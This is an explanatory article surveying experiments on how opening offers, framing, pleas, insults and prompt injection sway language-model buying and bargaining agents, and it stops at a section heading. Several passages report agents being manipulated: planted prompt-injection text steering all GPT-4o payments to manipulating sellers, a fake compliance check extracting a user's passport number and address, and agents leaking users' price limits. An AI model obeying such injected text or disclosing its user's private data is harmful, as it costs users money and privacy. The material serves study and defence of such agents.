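# How opening offers, decoys, ordering and wording exploit language-model agents in negotiations and marketplaces

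## Agents that buy, sell and bargain, and how a loss is measured

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses actions as well as words. Companies now sell such agents to the public as personal assistants whose work includes finding products, comparing offers, haggling, and placing orders on the user's card. The counterparty in each deal is a seller, buyer or platform whose interests differ from the user's. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments in which the counterparty changes only how it presents an offer. It may open with a very high price, add an unattractive extra option, move a product up the list or attach a line such as "best seller". These changes often alter the agent's choice and sometimes leave the user worse off.

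### How an agent shops

The model takes in text, and in many systems images, and produces text. The rest of the agent is software that runs the model in a loop. The user gives an instruction, such as to buy a used camera in good condition. The software adds a description of the available actions, and the model writes one of them, perhaps a search. The software runs the search and adds the results to the model's context, the running record of everything the model can use to produce its next output. The model then writes another action, and the loop continues until the agent buys something or gives up. On an ordinary website, the model receives the text of the page or a screenshot, and its actions are clicks and typing.

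*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which agents representing customers and businesses can take only five actions: search, send a text message, send an order proposal, send a payment, or fetch new messages. A customer's agent starts without information about which businesses can fill the order or at what price, and the businesses' agents start without information about the customer's budget or tastes, so they must get it by exchanging messages. In a negotiation, the other party therefore supplies the model's input. Its offer arrives as a message and is added to the context, and the model replies with a counter-offer, an acceptance or a refusal.

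The counterparty has written much of the agent's context by the time the agent decides. The user's one-sentence instruction appears in the same text as the product titles, reviews and sales talk, and the agent can check a seller's claim only by taking another action, such as opening another shop's page. The context also grows as the agent works. A search that returns a hundred businesses adds far more text than one that returns three, and the fact that should decide the choice, often a price, may be a few characters among many thousands.

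### What buying agents do in late 2026

Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States in September 2026. Meta says Muse can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). Its examples include selling a car and lowering a bill, so the user may be the seller or the buyer (Revell, *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*, 2026). OpenAI's rival product, Dots, appeared later the same month. It can browse, send email and make purchases, and on December 2 OpenAI extended it from the $100-a-month plan to the $20 one (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). One use OpenAI advertises in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* is noticing that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, and starting a price-match refund once the user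 approves.

For now a person usually confirms the payment. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how this works in Wallet, the payment feature that Dots uses. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over entirely, within limits they set on spending, categories or time periods. Such a confirmation screen should catch a wrong item or an alarming total. It protects much less against a moderate overpayment, because the user would have to know that the same item was available for less elsewhere, which the agent was supposed to find out.

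Agents still place very few orders, though the number is growing fast. Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026), a Chinese business site's article on the American Black Friday sales, cites data from the fraud-prevention firm Forter that put agents at about 0.4% of online transactions and 0.2% of their value. Muse placed 53% of agent orders in the latest week. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that agent orders during the sales week were 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season, and that the average agent order was $218, against $98 for direct purchases. If agents place unusually large orders, their share of value should exceed their share of transactions, so the figures presumably cover different sets of orders. They support little more than the conclusion that agents' share is well under 1%. Better-known statistics on AI traffic count human shoppers. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion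 Online* (2026) reports a 91% rise in AI traffic to US retail sites, which counts people who clicked a link in an AI service and then shopped for themselves.

Huxiu reports that more than 80% of agent orders still go through merchants' existing web pages. The rest use newer protocols that let an agent check out without operating the page. Most buying agents therefore get their information from pages that sellers built to persuade people.

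### Reservation price and surplus

Judging how badly an agent did in a deal requires knowing how well it could have done. Bargaining theory starts from the reservation price, the worst price a party would accept rather than walk away. Suppose a buyer values a camera at $60 and has no other way to get one, and the camera costs the seller $40. The buyer's reservation price is $60 and the seller's is $40. The $20 gap between them is the surplus, which the buyer and seller divide by bargaining.

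At a price *p* the buyer gains 60 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 40. The two gains always add up to $20, so each extra dollar in the price moves one dollar from the buyer to the seller. At $50 each side gains $10, while at $55 the buyer gains $5 and the seller $15. Above $60 the buyer would do better to walk away, and below $40 the seller would. If the two sides don't agree on a price, neither gains anything, so an agent that refuses every offer protects its user from overpaying but still serves that user badly.

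Alternatives change the calculation. If a second shop sells the same camera for $52, the buyer has no reason to pay the first seller more than $52. The reservation price in that negotiation falls to $52, although the camera is still worth $60 to the buyer. An agent that now agrees to $55 has obtained a gain of $5 and has nonetheless cost its user $3. A loss, then, is a comparison between what the user got and the best that was available:

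loss = (value − price of the best available option) − (value − price of the option the agent chose)

For a user who is selling, the same comparison runs the other way, with price minus cost in place of value minus price.

*Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's own summary of the simulated market, uses a similar measure. Each customer had a list of items and amenities, and a purchase had to include all of them to satisfy the request. The researchers scored such a purchase as the customer's valuations of the items minus the prices paid, and added the scores over all completed transactions to get what they call consumer welfare. They knew every valuation because they had invented the customers. With real buyers, a researcher sees prices and choices but not valuations such as the $60, and can be confident of a loss mainly where the agent paid more for something identical.

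### Influence, loss and exploitation

Discussions of these experiments tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first is that presentation influenced a choice. To show this, an experimenter gives the agent the same options many times, with and without the change in presentation, and compares how often the agent picks each one. The repetition is necessary because a model can give different outputs to the same input. The second claim is that the user lost by the change, which also requires showing that the new choice leaves the user with less surplus than the old one. The third is that the change was exploitation, which further requires showing that a counterparty made it on purpose and profited from it.

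Take two shops that offer the camera at $50, with the same delivery and the same right of return, and let one of them display a "best seller" badge. Suppose the agent, which used to pick each shop half the time, now picks the shop with the badge every time. As influence this is as strong as it can be, and it costs the user nothing. The gain is $10 either way, and the agent had to break the tie somehow. (The shop without the badge has a grievance, since it has lost all its sales, but the agent was not working for that shop.)

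If the shop with the badge raises its price by 15%, to $57.50, and the agent still buys there, the user's gain falls from $10 to $2.50. The 15% overpayment removes three quarters of the benefit of buying the camera. A study that reported only how often the agent chose the shop with the badge would report 100% in both cases.

The example depends on the cameras being the same and the agent being able to know it. When quality is uncertain, a badge may carry real information. A camera that many people have bought is perhaps less likely to be junk, and a careful human buyer might pay a few dollars more for it. If the products in an experiment differ, or the agent had reason to suspect that they did, the experiment can show that the agent was influenced without showing whether the user lost anything. If the badge is false, the user has lost money to a seller who lied, though the agent may have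 reasoned sensibly from what it read.

In the simulated market, customers could lose out even when no seller was exploiting their agents. When the researchers raised the limit on search results from 3 to 100, consumer welfare fell for every model they tried. It fell furthest for Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, from about 1,800 to 600, and Microsoft reports that this agent frequently contacted businesses that did not offer what the customer wanted. In another experiment in the same market, some sellers did try to steer the customers' agents. Their methods included prompt injection, which means planting text that tries to override an agent's instructions. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, every payment went to the manipulating sellers. That is exploitation in the ordinary sense, but payments measure only the sellers' revenue, and the customers' loss also depends on what they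 received for the money.

Bansal and colleagues found that all the models they tested strongly tended to accept the first proposal they received. The user loses only if a better proposal would have arrived later, and a seller who happens to answer quickly hasn't exploited anyone. But sellers who know about the tendency can profit by investing in speed instead of a better offer.

The user can also lose without the counterparty gaining. If a clumsy threat from the seller makes the agent turn down the camera at $50, the buyer and the seller are each $10 worse off. Influence can even help the user, as when the badge happens to be on the cheaper of two identical cameras.

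### A shifting preference or a misreading

Most published tests of these tactics used models released between 2023 and 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. The simulated market ran on models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whereas Dots, by Forlini's account, runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 series. A percentage measured on GPT-4o under one set of instructions is therefore poor evidence of how much a Dots user loses today. Even among the older models, the more recent ones were not consistently harder to sway. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, consumer welfare fell from a near-optimal 2,000 points to 1,400 with GPT-5, but only from 1,550 to 1,450 with the earlier GPT-4o.

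Why an agent's choice changes matters more than any single figure. The agent that pays $57.50 for the camera with the badge, when an identical one costs $50, may have an unstable preference, meaning that its ranking of outcomes shifts with the presentation. In that case, it has read correctly that the cameras are the same and that one is $7.50 cheaper, but it still ranks the more expensive one first, and would rank the cheaper one first if the badge were gone. Or its aim may always be to get this camera for as little as possible, and the fault lies in input handling, the steps by which the agent reads, selects and weighs the material in front of it. It may have missed the lower price on a long page, or taken the badge as proof of a better camera. The user overpays by $7.50 in both cases. The central question about these agents is which account fits the losses that researchers have measured.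 The answer matters in practice because setting the facts out clearly should help an agent that misreads them, but should do little for one that has read them correctly and still chooses the more expensive camera.

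## Opening offers in price bargaining

A seller can push up a price simply by asking for a lot at the start. The tactic relies on anchoring, in which a number stated early (the anchor) pulls later judgments or offers toward it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the effect in people in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, then asked volunteers what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median guess was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

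A wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, so the volunteers were making a mistake. An asking price may be informative, because the seller of a camera, for example, knows its condition and its cost. A high price may be a sign that the camera is good or that the seller can't go low, so a buyer who pays more after a high opening offer may be reasoning sensibly. The experiments on language-model agents differ a good deal in how well they rule out this explanation.

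### First price and final price

Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, built NegotiationArena, a platform on which two language models bargain. In its selling game, only the seller knows the object's production cost and only the buyer knows the most it will pay. The seller names the first price, and the two then take turns for up to ten rounds. To look for anchoring, the researchers ran 100 games in which a late-2023 version of GPT-4 played both sides. They drew the seller's cost from a range of 20 to 40 units of play money and the most the buyer would pay from a range of 60 to 80.

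Games with higher opening prices tended to have higher final prices, with a rank correlation of 0.716. The correlation would be 1 if ranking the games by opening price and by final price gave the same order, and around 0 if the two rankings were unrelated.

Anchoring probably doesn't explain all of the 0.716 correlation, because sellers' costs differed from game to game. A seller with a cost of 40 has reason to open higher than a seller with a cost of 20 and has less room to come down, so the first and last prices would rise together even if the buyer ignored the opening offer. The correlation shows that the first price predicts the last one, but not how much the opening offer influences the buyer.

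Evidence of anchoring also doesn't mean that sellers did well. In the platform's standard game, the seller's cost is 40 and the buyer's valuation is 60, as with the camera in the earlier examples. Most pairs of models settled below the midpoint of 50, and GPT-4 as a buyer paid 41 on average, which gave it 19 of the 20 units of surplus. Anchoring means that the final price changes with the opening offer, which can happen even when the buyer gets most of the surplus.

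Bianchi and colleagues also found that each new proposal tended to lie close to the average of the previous two, so both sides were splitting the difference, as people often do. GPT-4 did something similar even when it made no sense. When the researchers raised the buyer's willingness to pay to about ten times the seller's cost, the buyer answered the seller's first price with a *higher* one in 41% of games, compared with 11% for an ordinary buyer. Instructing the buyer to be self-interested made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 treated negotiating as meeting in the middle, even when there was no reason to move.

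### The arithmetic of splitting the difference

If both sides follow this habit exactly, the effect of the opening is easy to calculate. Suppose the seller opens, the buyer replies, and every later offer is the average of the two before it. Take any two consecutive offers, *x* and then *y*, and work out *x* + 2*y*. The next offer is (*x* + *y*)/2, so the same sum for the next pair is

*y* + 2 × (*x* + *y*)/2 = *x* + 2*y*

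The sum therefore stays the same throughout the negotiation. Meanwhile the gap between consecutive offers halves at every step, so the offers close in on a single price *p*, where the sum is *p* + 2*p* = 3*p*. Setting this equal to its value at the start gives

settling price = (first offer + 2 × second offer) / 3

Suppose again that the camera is worth $60 to the buyer and costs the seller $40, and that the buyer answers any opening offer with $45. If the seller opens at $70, the next offers are $57.50, $51.25, $54.38 and $52.81, and the price settles at $53.33, so the buyer keeps $6.67 of the $20 surplus. If the seller opens at $100, the next offers are $72.50, $58.75, $65.63 and $62.19, and the price settles at $63.33. Opening $30 higher earns the seller another $10, and the buyer pays $3.33 more than the camera is worth to them.

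A buyer that checks every offer against its $60 reservation price will not pay $63.33, because it will refuse to bid $62.19. But the check does not constrain bids at or below $60. If the seller opens at $90, the two sides meet at exactly $60, and the seller gets the whole surplus even though the buyer never exceeds its limit.

The buyer's better defence is its reply, which counts twice as much as the opening. The buyer can cancel the extra $30 in the seller's opening by replying just $15 lower, at $30 instead of $45. If the buyer lets a high opening pull its reply upward, both terms of the formula raise the price. Real negotiations stop after a few rounds, when someone accepts, so the formula is only a rough guide to where they end.

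### Telling the seller to open high

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested experimentally what a seller gains by changing its opening, which a correlation across games can't establish. They took 161 items from a collection of bargaining dialogues based on the classified advertising site Craigslist. Each item had a target price for the seller and a lower one for the buyer. One model played both sides, with randomly chosen personalities, and the researchers ran two negotiations per item in each condition, for a total of 322 per condition. In the control condition, they gave the seller no advice about its opening. In the other, they explained the anchoring effect to the seller and told it to start above its target price, but let it choose how far above.

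To score a deal, they computed the buyer's utility as

(buyer's maximum price − price paid) / (buyer's maximum price − buyer's target price)

which is 1 when the buyer gets its target price, 0 when it pays its maximum and negative above that. With GPT-4o on both sides, the buyer's average utility fell from −0.04 to −0.41 when the seller had instructions to open high. It fell significantly for the other three models too. All four date from 2024.

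These utilities are easier to read as prices. For scoring, the researchers set the buyer's maximum 70% of the way from the buyer's target up to the seller's target, so each average utility can be converted into an average position between the two targets.

| Model on both sides | Buyer's utility, ordinary seller | Buyer's utility, seller told to open high | Price's position between the targets, ordinary seller | Price's position, seller told to open high |
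|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.41 | 73% | 99% |
| GPT-4 | 0.20 | −0.34 | 56% | 94% |
| Llama 3 | 0.42 | −0.21 | 41% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.02 | −0.39 | 69% | 97% |

At 0% the buyer would pay its own target price, and at 100% the seller would get its target. With GPT-4o, then, the instruction moved the average deal from about three quarters of the way to almost exactly what the seller wanted. Llama 3 started out as the best buyer of the four and lost the most. (A warning to the buyers about the tactic reduced the loss, as did a reasoning model in some pairings.)

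The negative utilities don't show that buyers accepted deals they should have refused, because the researchers invented the maximum price for scoring and never gave it to the agents. The buyer's instructions contained a target price and permission to pay more "if the item is really good or there are other perks", which the researchers included to keep negotiations from breaking down. Those instructions set no price at which the buyer should walk away. The experiment still supports a comparison between conditions, in which buyers with the same instructions paid more for the same items.

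A second difficulty is that telling the seller to exploit anchoring may change more than its opening offer, as it apparently did in one pair of dialogues that Takenami and colleagues print in full. GPT-4o plays both sides, bargaining over an apartment with a target of $2,550 for the seller and $1,530 for the buyer.

| | Ordinary seller | Seller told to open high |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's opening | $2,550 | $2,750 |
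| Buyer's reply | $1,530 | $1,530 |
| Seller's second price | $2,300 | $2,650 |
| Buyer's second offer | $1,900 | $1,900 |
| Seller's third price, which the buyer accepts | $2,150 | $2,450 |

The opening offer rose by $200 and the final price by $300. The seller came down by $400 in the first dialogue but only $300 in the second, so a third of the increase came from smaller concessions. The buyer made the same counter-offers in both dialogues, although in the second it gave a range of $1,800 to $2,000 around its $1,900. Only the price it was prepared to accept changed. The more expensive deal also came with talk of including some utilities and more flexible lease terms, so part of the extra $300 may have paid for those benefits.

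We can't tell from two dialogues how common this is. But given the objection, we can't claim that the opening number alone caused the whole drop in utility. The measured effect is that of telling a seller to use the tactic, including whatever else that seller then does differently. This is arguably the effect that matters to a user whose agent is buying, since a real seller who opens high can also concede slowly.

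After each negotiation, Takenami and colleagues had both agents rate their satisfaction on a 16-item questionnaire, using a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-4o buyers gave slightly higher scores after the worse deals. Their average rose from 4.96 to 5.00 for the outcome and from 5.30 to 5.42 for the process. In 32 of the 50 cases that the researchers read closely, the buyer who had paid more reported more satisfaction. Llama 3 buyers showed the same pattern, while the scores of GPT-4 and Qwen2.5 buyers hardly changed. The researchers' explanation is that a large discount from a high price counts as a success.

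The differences are small, and the absolute scores mean little, because the buyers' scores were noticeably higher across the board when the researchers had GPT-4o answer the questionnaire again from the finished transcripts. But the scores were still higher after a high opening than after an ordinary one. A user who asks such an agent whether it got a good deal should therefore not expect the answer to include a warning.

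### Changing only the number

The cleanest test would change only the opening price and keep the seller's costs and instructions fixed. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) comes close in AgoraBench, a set of simulated markets. Three of Google's Gemini models bargained for a camera that the seller first offered at $550 or $520. In a third version, the buyer named the first price.

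| Buyer | Average price, seller opens at $550 | Average price, seller opens at $520 | Average price, buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

All three paid more when the opening offer was $30 higher, by $12.50, $14.80 and $5.40, or $10.90 on average. If they had split the difference exactly, the increase would have been $10. The match may be luck, because Oh and colleagues give no margins of error for these averages and the difference for Gemini 1.5 Flash is small enough to be noise. Still, the size is plausible, and a hidden difference in the seller's costs is a much less likely explanation here than in NegotiationArena. A buyer could, however, take the higher price as a sign of a better camera.

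The third version fits the formula less well. Suppose the seller offers $70 and the buyer offers $45, whoever goes first. The formula gives a price of $53.33 if the seller opens and $61.67 if the buyer opens, because the second offer counts twice. Buyers should therefore pay more when they open, but two of the three Gemini models paid less, probably because the seller's reply isn't fixed and a low first bid lowers it. If so, anchoring also works on sellers, partly through their first reply. The third model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, paid slightly more when it went first than under either of the seller's openings.

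A buyer can also abandon its own anchor. In one AgoraBench dialogue, GPT-4o mini, acting as the buyer, offered $480, dropped to $475 and then $450, and later went back to $480 before agreeing. People rarely retreat from an offer in this way, and a seller who sees it learns that the $450 offer was never firm.

These prices had already appeared in *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025), and the Gemini models date from 2023 and 2024. The 2026 paper also tests newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it doesn't vary the opening price for them.

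### Opening offers against a theoretical benchmark

The best evidence on more recent models comes from a more complicated game. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between a supplier and a retailer, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The most capable were GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max, all from the second half of 2025. The supplier makes a product for $30 a unit, the retailer sells it for $60, and they bargain over a quantity and a total payment. Only the retailer, who is the buyer, knows whether demand will be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40). The supplier considers the two equally likely. Each extra round reduces both sides' payoffs by known factors, which represent their patience.

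Liang and Xu compare the agents with perfectly rational players in a Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium, where each player makes the best choice given its beliefs and updates those beliefs by the rules of probability as offers come in. In this equilibrium, a buyer that opens reveals its demand by the quantity it asks for. A seller that opens proposes a contract that a high-demand buyer will accept and a low-demand buyer will answer with a counter-offer, so the response reveals the demand. Rational players would need 1.25 rounds on average. In the main experiment, where each model bargained against a copy of itself, the agents took 2.98 rounds, though they reached a deal 98.9% of the time.

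Liang and Xu then correlate the opening terms with the final ones.

| Who opens | Buyer's demand | Correlation for quantity | Correlation for payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Both combined | 0.911 | 0.862 |
| Buyer | High | 0.349 | 0.687 |
| Buyer | Low | 0.310 | 0.628 |
| Seller | Both combined | 0.164 | 0.381 |
| Seller | High | 0.435 | 0.725 |
| Seller | Low | 0.269 | 0.478 |

Most of the quantity correlation in the first row comes from differences in buyers' demand, although it looks like extremely strong anchoring. High-demand buyers opened by asking for 77.8 units on average and low-demand buyers for 41.6, and the final contracts reflected the same demand. Among buyers with the same demand, the correlation drops to about a third. This is the best example in these experiments of an opening that predicts the outcome because it reflects the buyer's demand. The payment correlations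 fall much less when buyers are split by demand, to 0.687 and 0.628.

When sellers open, the combined correlations are far weaker, and Liang and Xu conclude that sellers' openings are weaker anchors. But here, combining the low-demand and high-demand groups lowers the correlations instead of raising them. Sellers, who don't know the demand, opened at 60.5 units on average, roughly halfway between the two cases, and the contracts then moved up or down depending on the buyer. Within each group, the seller's opening predicts payments less well than the buyer's when demand is low (0.478 against 0.628) but slightly better when demand is high (0.725 against 0.687).

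Even these correlations within groups don't reflect anchoring alone. They combine nine models and four settings of patience, and a model that bargains aggressively will both open and finish with better terms for itself. Making the first offer also brought little advantage in itself. Buyers got 54.1% of the surplus when they opened and 52.8% when the seller did. By contrast, the buyer's share ranged from about 40% to 71% depending on which side was more patient, compared with a theoretical range of 13% to 91%. All nine models produced splits closer to even than theory predicts, as one would expect of agents that tend to meet in the middle.

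An extreme opening offer may win more of the surplus against a softer opponent. When Liang and Xu matched the three most capable models against each other, Gemini-3-Pro typically began by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus. It ended up with 66.7% as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller, the largest share of the three models in each role. Against a copy of itself, it split the surplus almost evenly. This comparison can't isolate the effect of its openings, because Gemini-3-Pro differs from the other two models in many other ways.

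Unlike the agents in Takenami and colleagues' study, Liang and Xu's agents could work out a walk-away price, because they were given the formulas for their profits and told to reject any contract that would lose money. When each model bargained against a copy of itself, the three most capable models never accepted such a contract. The three mid-tier models did so in 0.6% of deals and the weakest three in 19.2%, with GPT-4o mini the worst at 36.2%. Three of the 1,440 negotiations among the three most capable models ended in a loss-making deal, each with Qwen3-Max as the seller. A capable agent that can work out its walk-away price will therefore probably respect it. The remaining danger from a high opening offer is that the agent agrees to a price below that limit but gets an unfavourable share of the surplus, as in the arithmetic above.

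### Knowing what the other side wants

Splitting the difference might be a reasonable fallback for an agent that knows nothing about the other side. If so, an agent that has information about its counterparty should no longer depend on the opening offer. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do with such information in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. A buyer and a seller negotiated a car sale over ten terms: price, delivery time, down payment, trade-in value, model, color, interior, warranty, service and accessories. Both agents were Qwen3-235B-A22B, a 2025 model from Alibaba that writes out its reasoning before each offer, and the researchers repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1.

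Each agent has a private weight for each term of the contract, and the contract's value to the agent is the weighted sum of its terms. For example, a sedan can cost the buyer between $20,000 and $45,000. A price of $35,000 is 60% of the way up that range, so it lowers the contract's value by 0.12 for a buyer whose weight on price is −0.2. The researchers drew new weights for every trial and rescaled the results so that an agent's worst possible contract scores 0 and its ideal contract scores 1.

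Random weights create room for trades that help both sides. A buyer who cares much more about the warranty than the price should pay extra for the warranty, and one with the opposite priorities should give it up for a discount. The final price should therefore depend on how much each side cares about price. In 123 deals for sedans, it depended little on either side's weight on price and followed the first price anyone proposed much more closely.

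The agents chose their own openings in these deals, so this is again a correlation, and the researchers plot it without giving a coefficient. The permitted price ranges were the same in every trial, so a high opening couldn't reflect a high production cost, as it might have in NegotiationArena. It could reflect a seller who cared a lot about price, but then the final price should also have tracked the weight the seller gave to price. A high opening might still have come with better terms elsewhere in the contract, which a comparison of prices alone would miss.

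In the main experiment, Cosentino and colleagues gave a ranked list of the other side's priorities to the buyer, the seller, both or neither, and ran 100 trials of each version.

| Who gets the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | Trials without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
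| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller the buyer's priorities improved the buyer's result by 0.069 and worsened the seller's by 0.044, although a good negotiator could have used that information to charge more. The buyer gained little from knowing the seller's priorities.

The agents had understood the lists. The researchers used another language model to extract what each agent believed the other side wanted from the agent's written reasoning, and checked those beliefs against the true weights. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important terms and got the direction right. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers were right more than 70% of the time, while sellers caught up more slowly. Agents without a list also did better than chance, because they had inferred some of the other side's preferences from the conversation. In one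 example, the buyer correctly identified the seller's main wishes (a higher price, a sedan and annual service) before either side made an offer.

The agents did not ask for something in return when they made concessions. When an agent moved its offer toward what it thought the other side wanted, the new offer on average barely improved the terms that mattered most to that agent, or made them worse. Sellers gave in more than buyers did. When the two disagreed about a feature such as the interior or the warranty, the buyer got its way in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers who gave in on the car model or the interior received about the same price as sellers who got their choice, with an average difference of less than $1,000.

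In this game, the agents often knew what the other side wanted and stated it correctly, but then bargained as if it had no bearing on the price. So ignorance of what the other side wants can't explain the first price's influence here.

Cosentino and colleagues tested a remedy that required the agent to write a plan before each offer, naming a term it would concede, a term it wanted in return and a concrete package combining them. They judged the deals partly by their distance from the nearest Pareto-efficient contract, meaning one that nobody could change to help one side without hurting the other. Among informed agents, the plan did not improve efficiency. The distance was 0.053 without it and 0.058 with it, and the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%. Among agents without information about the other side, the distance went from 0.084 to 0.095, and 5% of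 negotiations failed either way. Giving both sides the lists of priorities had done more for efficiency.

The transcripts suggest why. In one, the buyer proposed a sensible exchange, and the seller answered with a different one that was just as sensible on its own but conflicted with the buyer's. Each agent could describe a good trade when the template required one, but neither built its next offer on the trade the other had just proposed.

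## Pleading, threats and pressure in conversation

A counterparty can also gain through what it says, without changing its offers. Suppose the seller of the camera asks $55, and the buyer's agent would normally bargain the price down to $50. If the seller adds that the rent is due on Friday and the agent therefore accepts $55, the seller has gained $5 at the buyer's expense.

Pleas, threats and insults can carry information, though it doesn't always help the speaker. A seller who must pay the rent by Friday can't wait for a better buyer, so a buyer who believes the story has reason to offer less. A threat to sell to someone else may be true, in which case offering more can be sensible. An insult reveals almost nothing about the item or the seller's alternatives. Paying more after a plea or an insult is therefore harder to justify than paying more after a high asking price, unless the agent's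 user wants to be generous.

The effect of pleading or threats is hard to measure because agents that use them usually make different offers too. Similarly, one of Takenami and colleagues' sellers also conceded more slowly when told to open high. A clean test would keep the offers fixed and vary only the accompanying words.

### Begging and insults between copies of GPT-4

Bianchi and colleagues, who found that first prices predict final ones, also tested what GPT-4 could gain by behaving differently. In one version, they told it to fake desperation and beg. In the other, which they called "cunning", they told it to be sly and to humiliate and insult its opponent. The opponent was always an ordinary GPT-4, which moved first. The researchers ran 80 games per pairing in each of three settings: the selling game, an exchange of two kinds of resources, and a version of the ultimatum game.

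In this version of the ultimatum game, the first player holds $100 and the two players negotiate over several turns about how to divide it. If they don't agree, neither gets anything. An ordinary second player almost never got more than half, but a cunning one won 82% of the games that ended in an unequal split. Feigning desperation also made the second player win much more often, and Bianchi and colleagues report that it could raise a player's payoff by 20%.

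The 82% excludes ties, which include every game that ended without a deal. Across all games, the cunning player averaged about $49, roughly the same as an ordinary player, because the insults sometimes won a large share and sometimes prevented a deal. For example, if every deal had brought the cunning player $65, an average of $49 would mean that about a quarter of the games ended with nothing. The insults would then earn the cunning player nothing extra, while its opponent would average only about $26, roughly half of what an even split would have brought.

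Bianchi and colleagues print two replies that differ in both tone and bargaining. An ordinary second player, offered half the money, reasoned that this was very generous and that it should accept. A cunning one mocked the same offer, demanded at least $70 and finished with $65. A polite player who turned down $50 and asked for $70 might have done just as well, so the experiment can't show how much the insults contributed.

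### Pressure with the concessions held fixed

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) avoids this problem by having a script play the counterparty. Its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, contains 252 situations, such as a disputed refund, a medical bill or the sale of a bicycle. Each comes in seven versions that differ only in the counterparty's tactic. The script opens with a fixed offer. Whenever the agent refuses or makes a counter-offer, the script moves its offer a set fraction of the way to its limit, and it accepts any proposal within that limit. In four versions, the script makes concessions on the same schedule as in a cooperative control version and changes only its language.

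The user is also simulated, and gives the agent a reservation price, a range of terms the agent may accept only after asking, and private facts, some of which it must not mention. Liu's main score, faithful success, requires the agent to make a deal within the user's limit if one is possible and no deal otherwise, without committing a breach along the way. The agent commits a breach if it accepts terms worse than the limit or takes a step that needed the user's approval without getting it. It also commits a breach if it reveals the limit, a bargaining weakness such as a deadline, or a sensitive personal fact.

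Liu tested 17 models with downloadable weights, released in 2025 and 2026, with their step-by-step reasoning switched off or set low. The averages were as follows.

| Counterparty's tactic | Are its offers different from the control? | Faithful success | Change in faithful success | Change in share of negotiations with a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative control | – | 38% | – | – |
| False deadline | No | 37% | 0 pp | +1 pp |
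| Invented legal or policy cap | No | 38% | +1 pp | 0 pp |
| Pretext for asking for private information | No | 35% | −3 pp | +4 pp |
| Prompt injection | No | 25% | −12 pp | +16 pp |
| Lowball offer and slow concessions | Yes | 30% | −7 pp | +6 pp |
| Stonewalling | Yes | 29% | −9 pp | +3 pp |

(The changes come from unrounded figures, so they don't always match the column before.)

False deadlines and appeals to authority had no detectable effect, while the two tactics that changed the offers clearly hurt the agents, partly because they made the task harder. An agent has at most ten turns, and a counterparty that starts further away and concedes slowly uses more of them. Stonewalling combines offers with talk. Stonewalling institutions, such as insurers, falsely claimed that their offer was final and that no appeal existed. The agents escalated the dispute in only 56% of these cases.

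In the false-deadline version, the counterparty says its offer is about to expire when the offer would in fact keep improving. An agent that hurries to accept an adequate offer costs its user money but still gets full marks, because faithful success doesn't depend on the price as long as the deal is within the user's limit. Liu's figures therefore show that false deadlines didn't lead agents to commit more breaches, but not whether users got worse prices. None of the seven versions involves begging or insults.

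The agents' own disclosures were a bigger problem than the deadlines. Depending on the model, agents revealed the user's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. The pretexts raised this rate by only 1 percentage point on average, so when counterparties learned the limit, they usually hadn't needed a pretext. In one case, an internet provider had offered a $140 credit. The agent asked for $165 but threatened a formal complaint if it couldn't get "at or above $145", and the deal closed at $145.

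To measure the effect of such a slip, Liu added a sentence to the agent's first message that stated the user's limit and that only the counterparty could see. Surplus runs from 0 for a deal at the user's limit to 1 for the best deal an agent could get without a breach. When the agent reached a deal both with and without the sentence, and had otherwise kept the limit secret, the sentence lowered surplus by 0.30 for one small model and 0.32 for another. The scripted counterparty takes full advantage of the limit by offering exactly that amount and refusing to move. Liu notes that counterparties run by language models often fail to take advantage of a limit they know, so a real slip may lower surplus by less.

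Prompt injection did the most damage of any tactic. In one example, the counterparty's message contained a fake "automated compliance check" rather than an argument that the deal was good. The check required agents to confirm the customer's passport number and home address, and Google's Gemma 4 12B supplied both.

### A buyer trained by reinforcement learning

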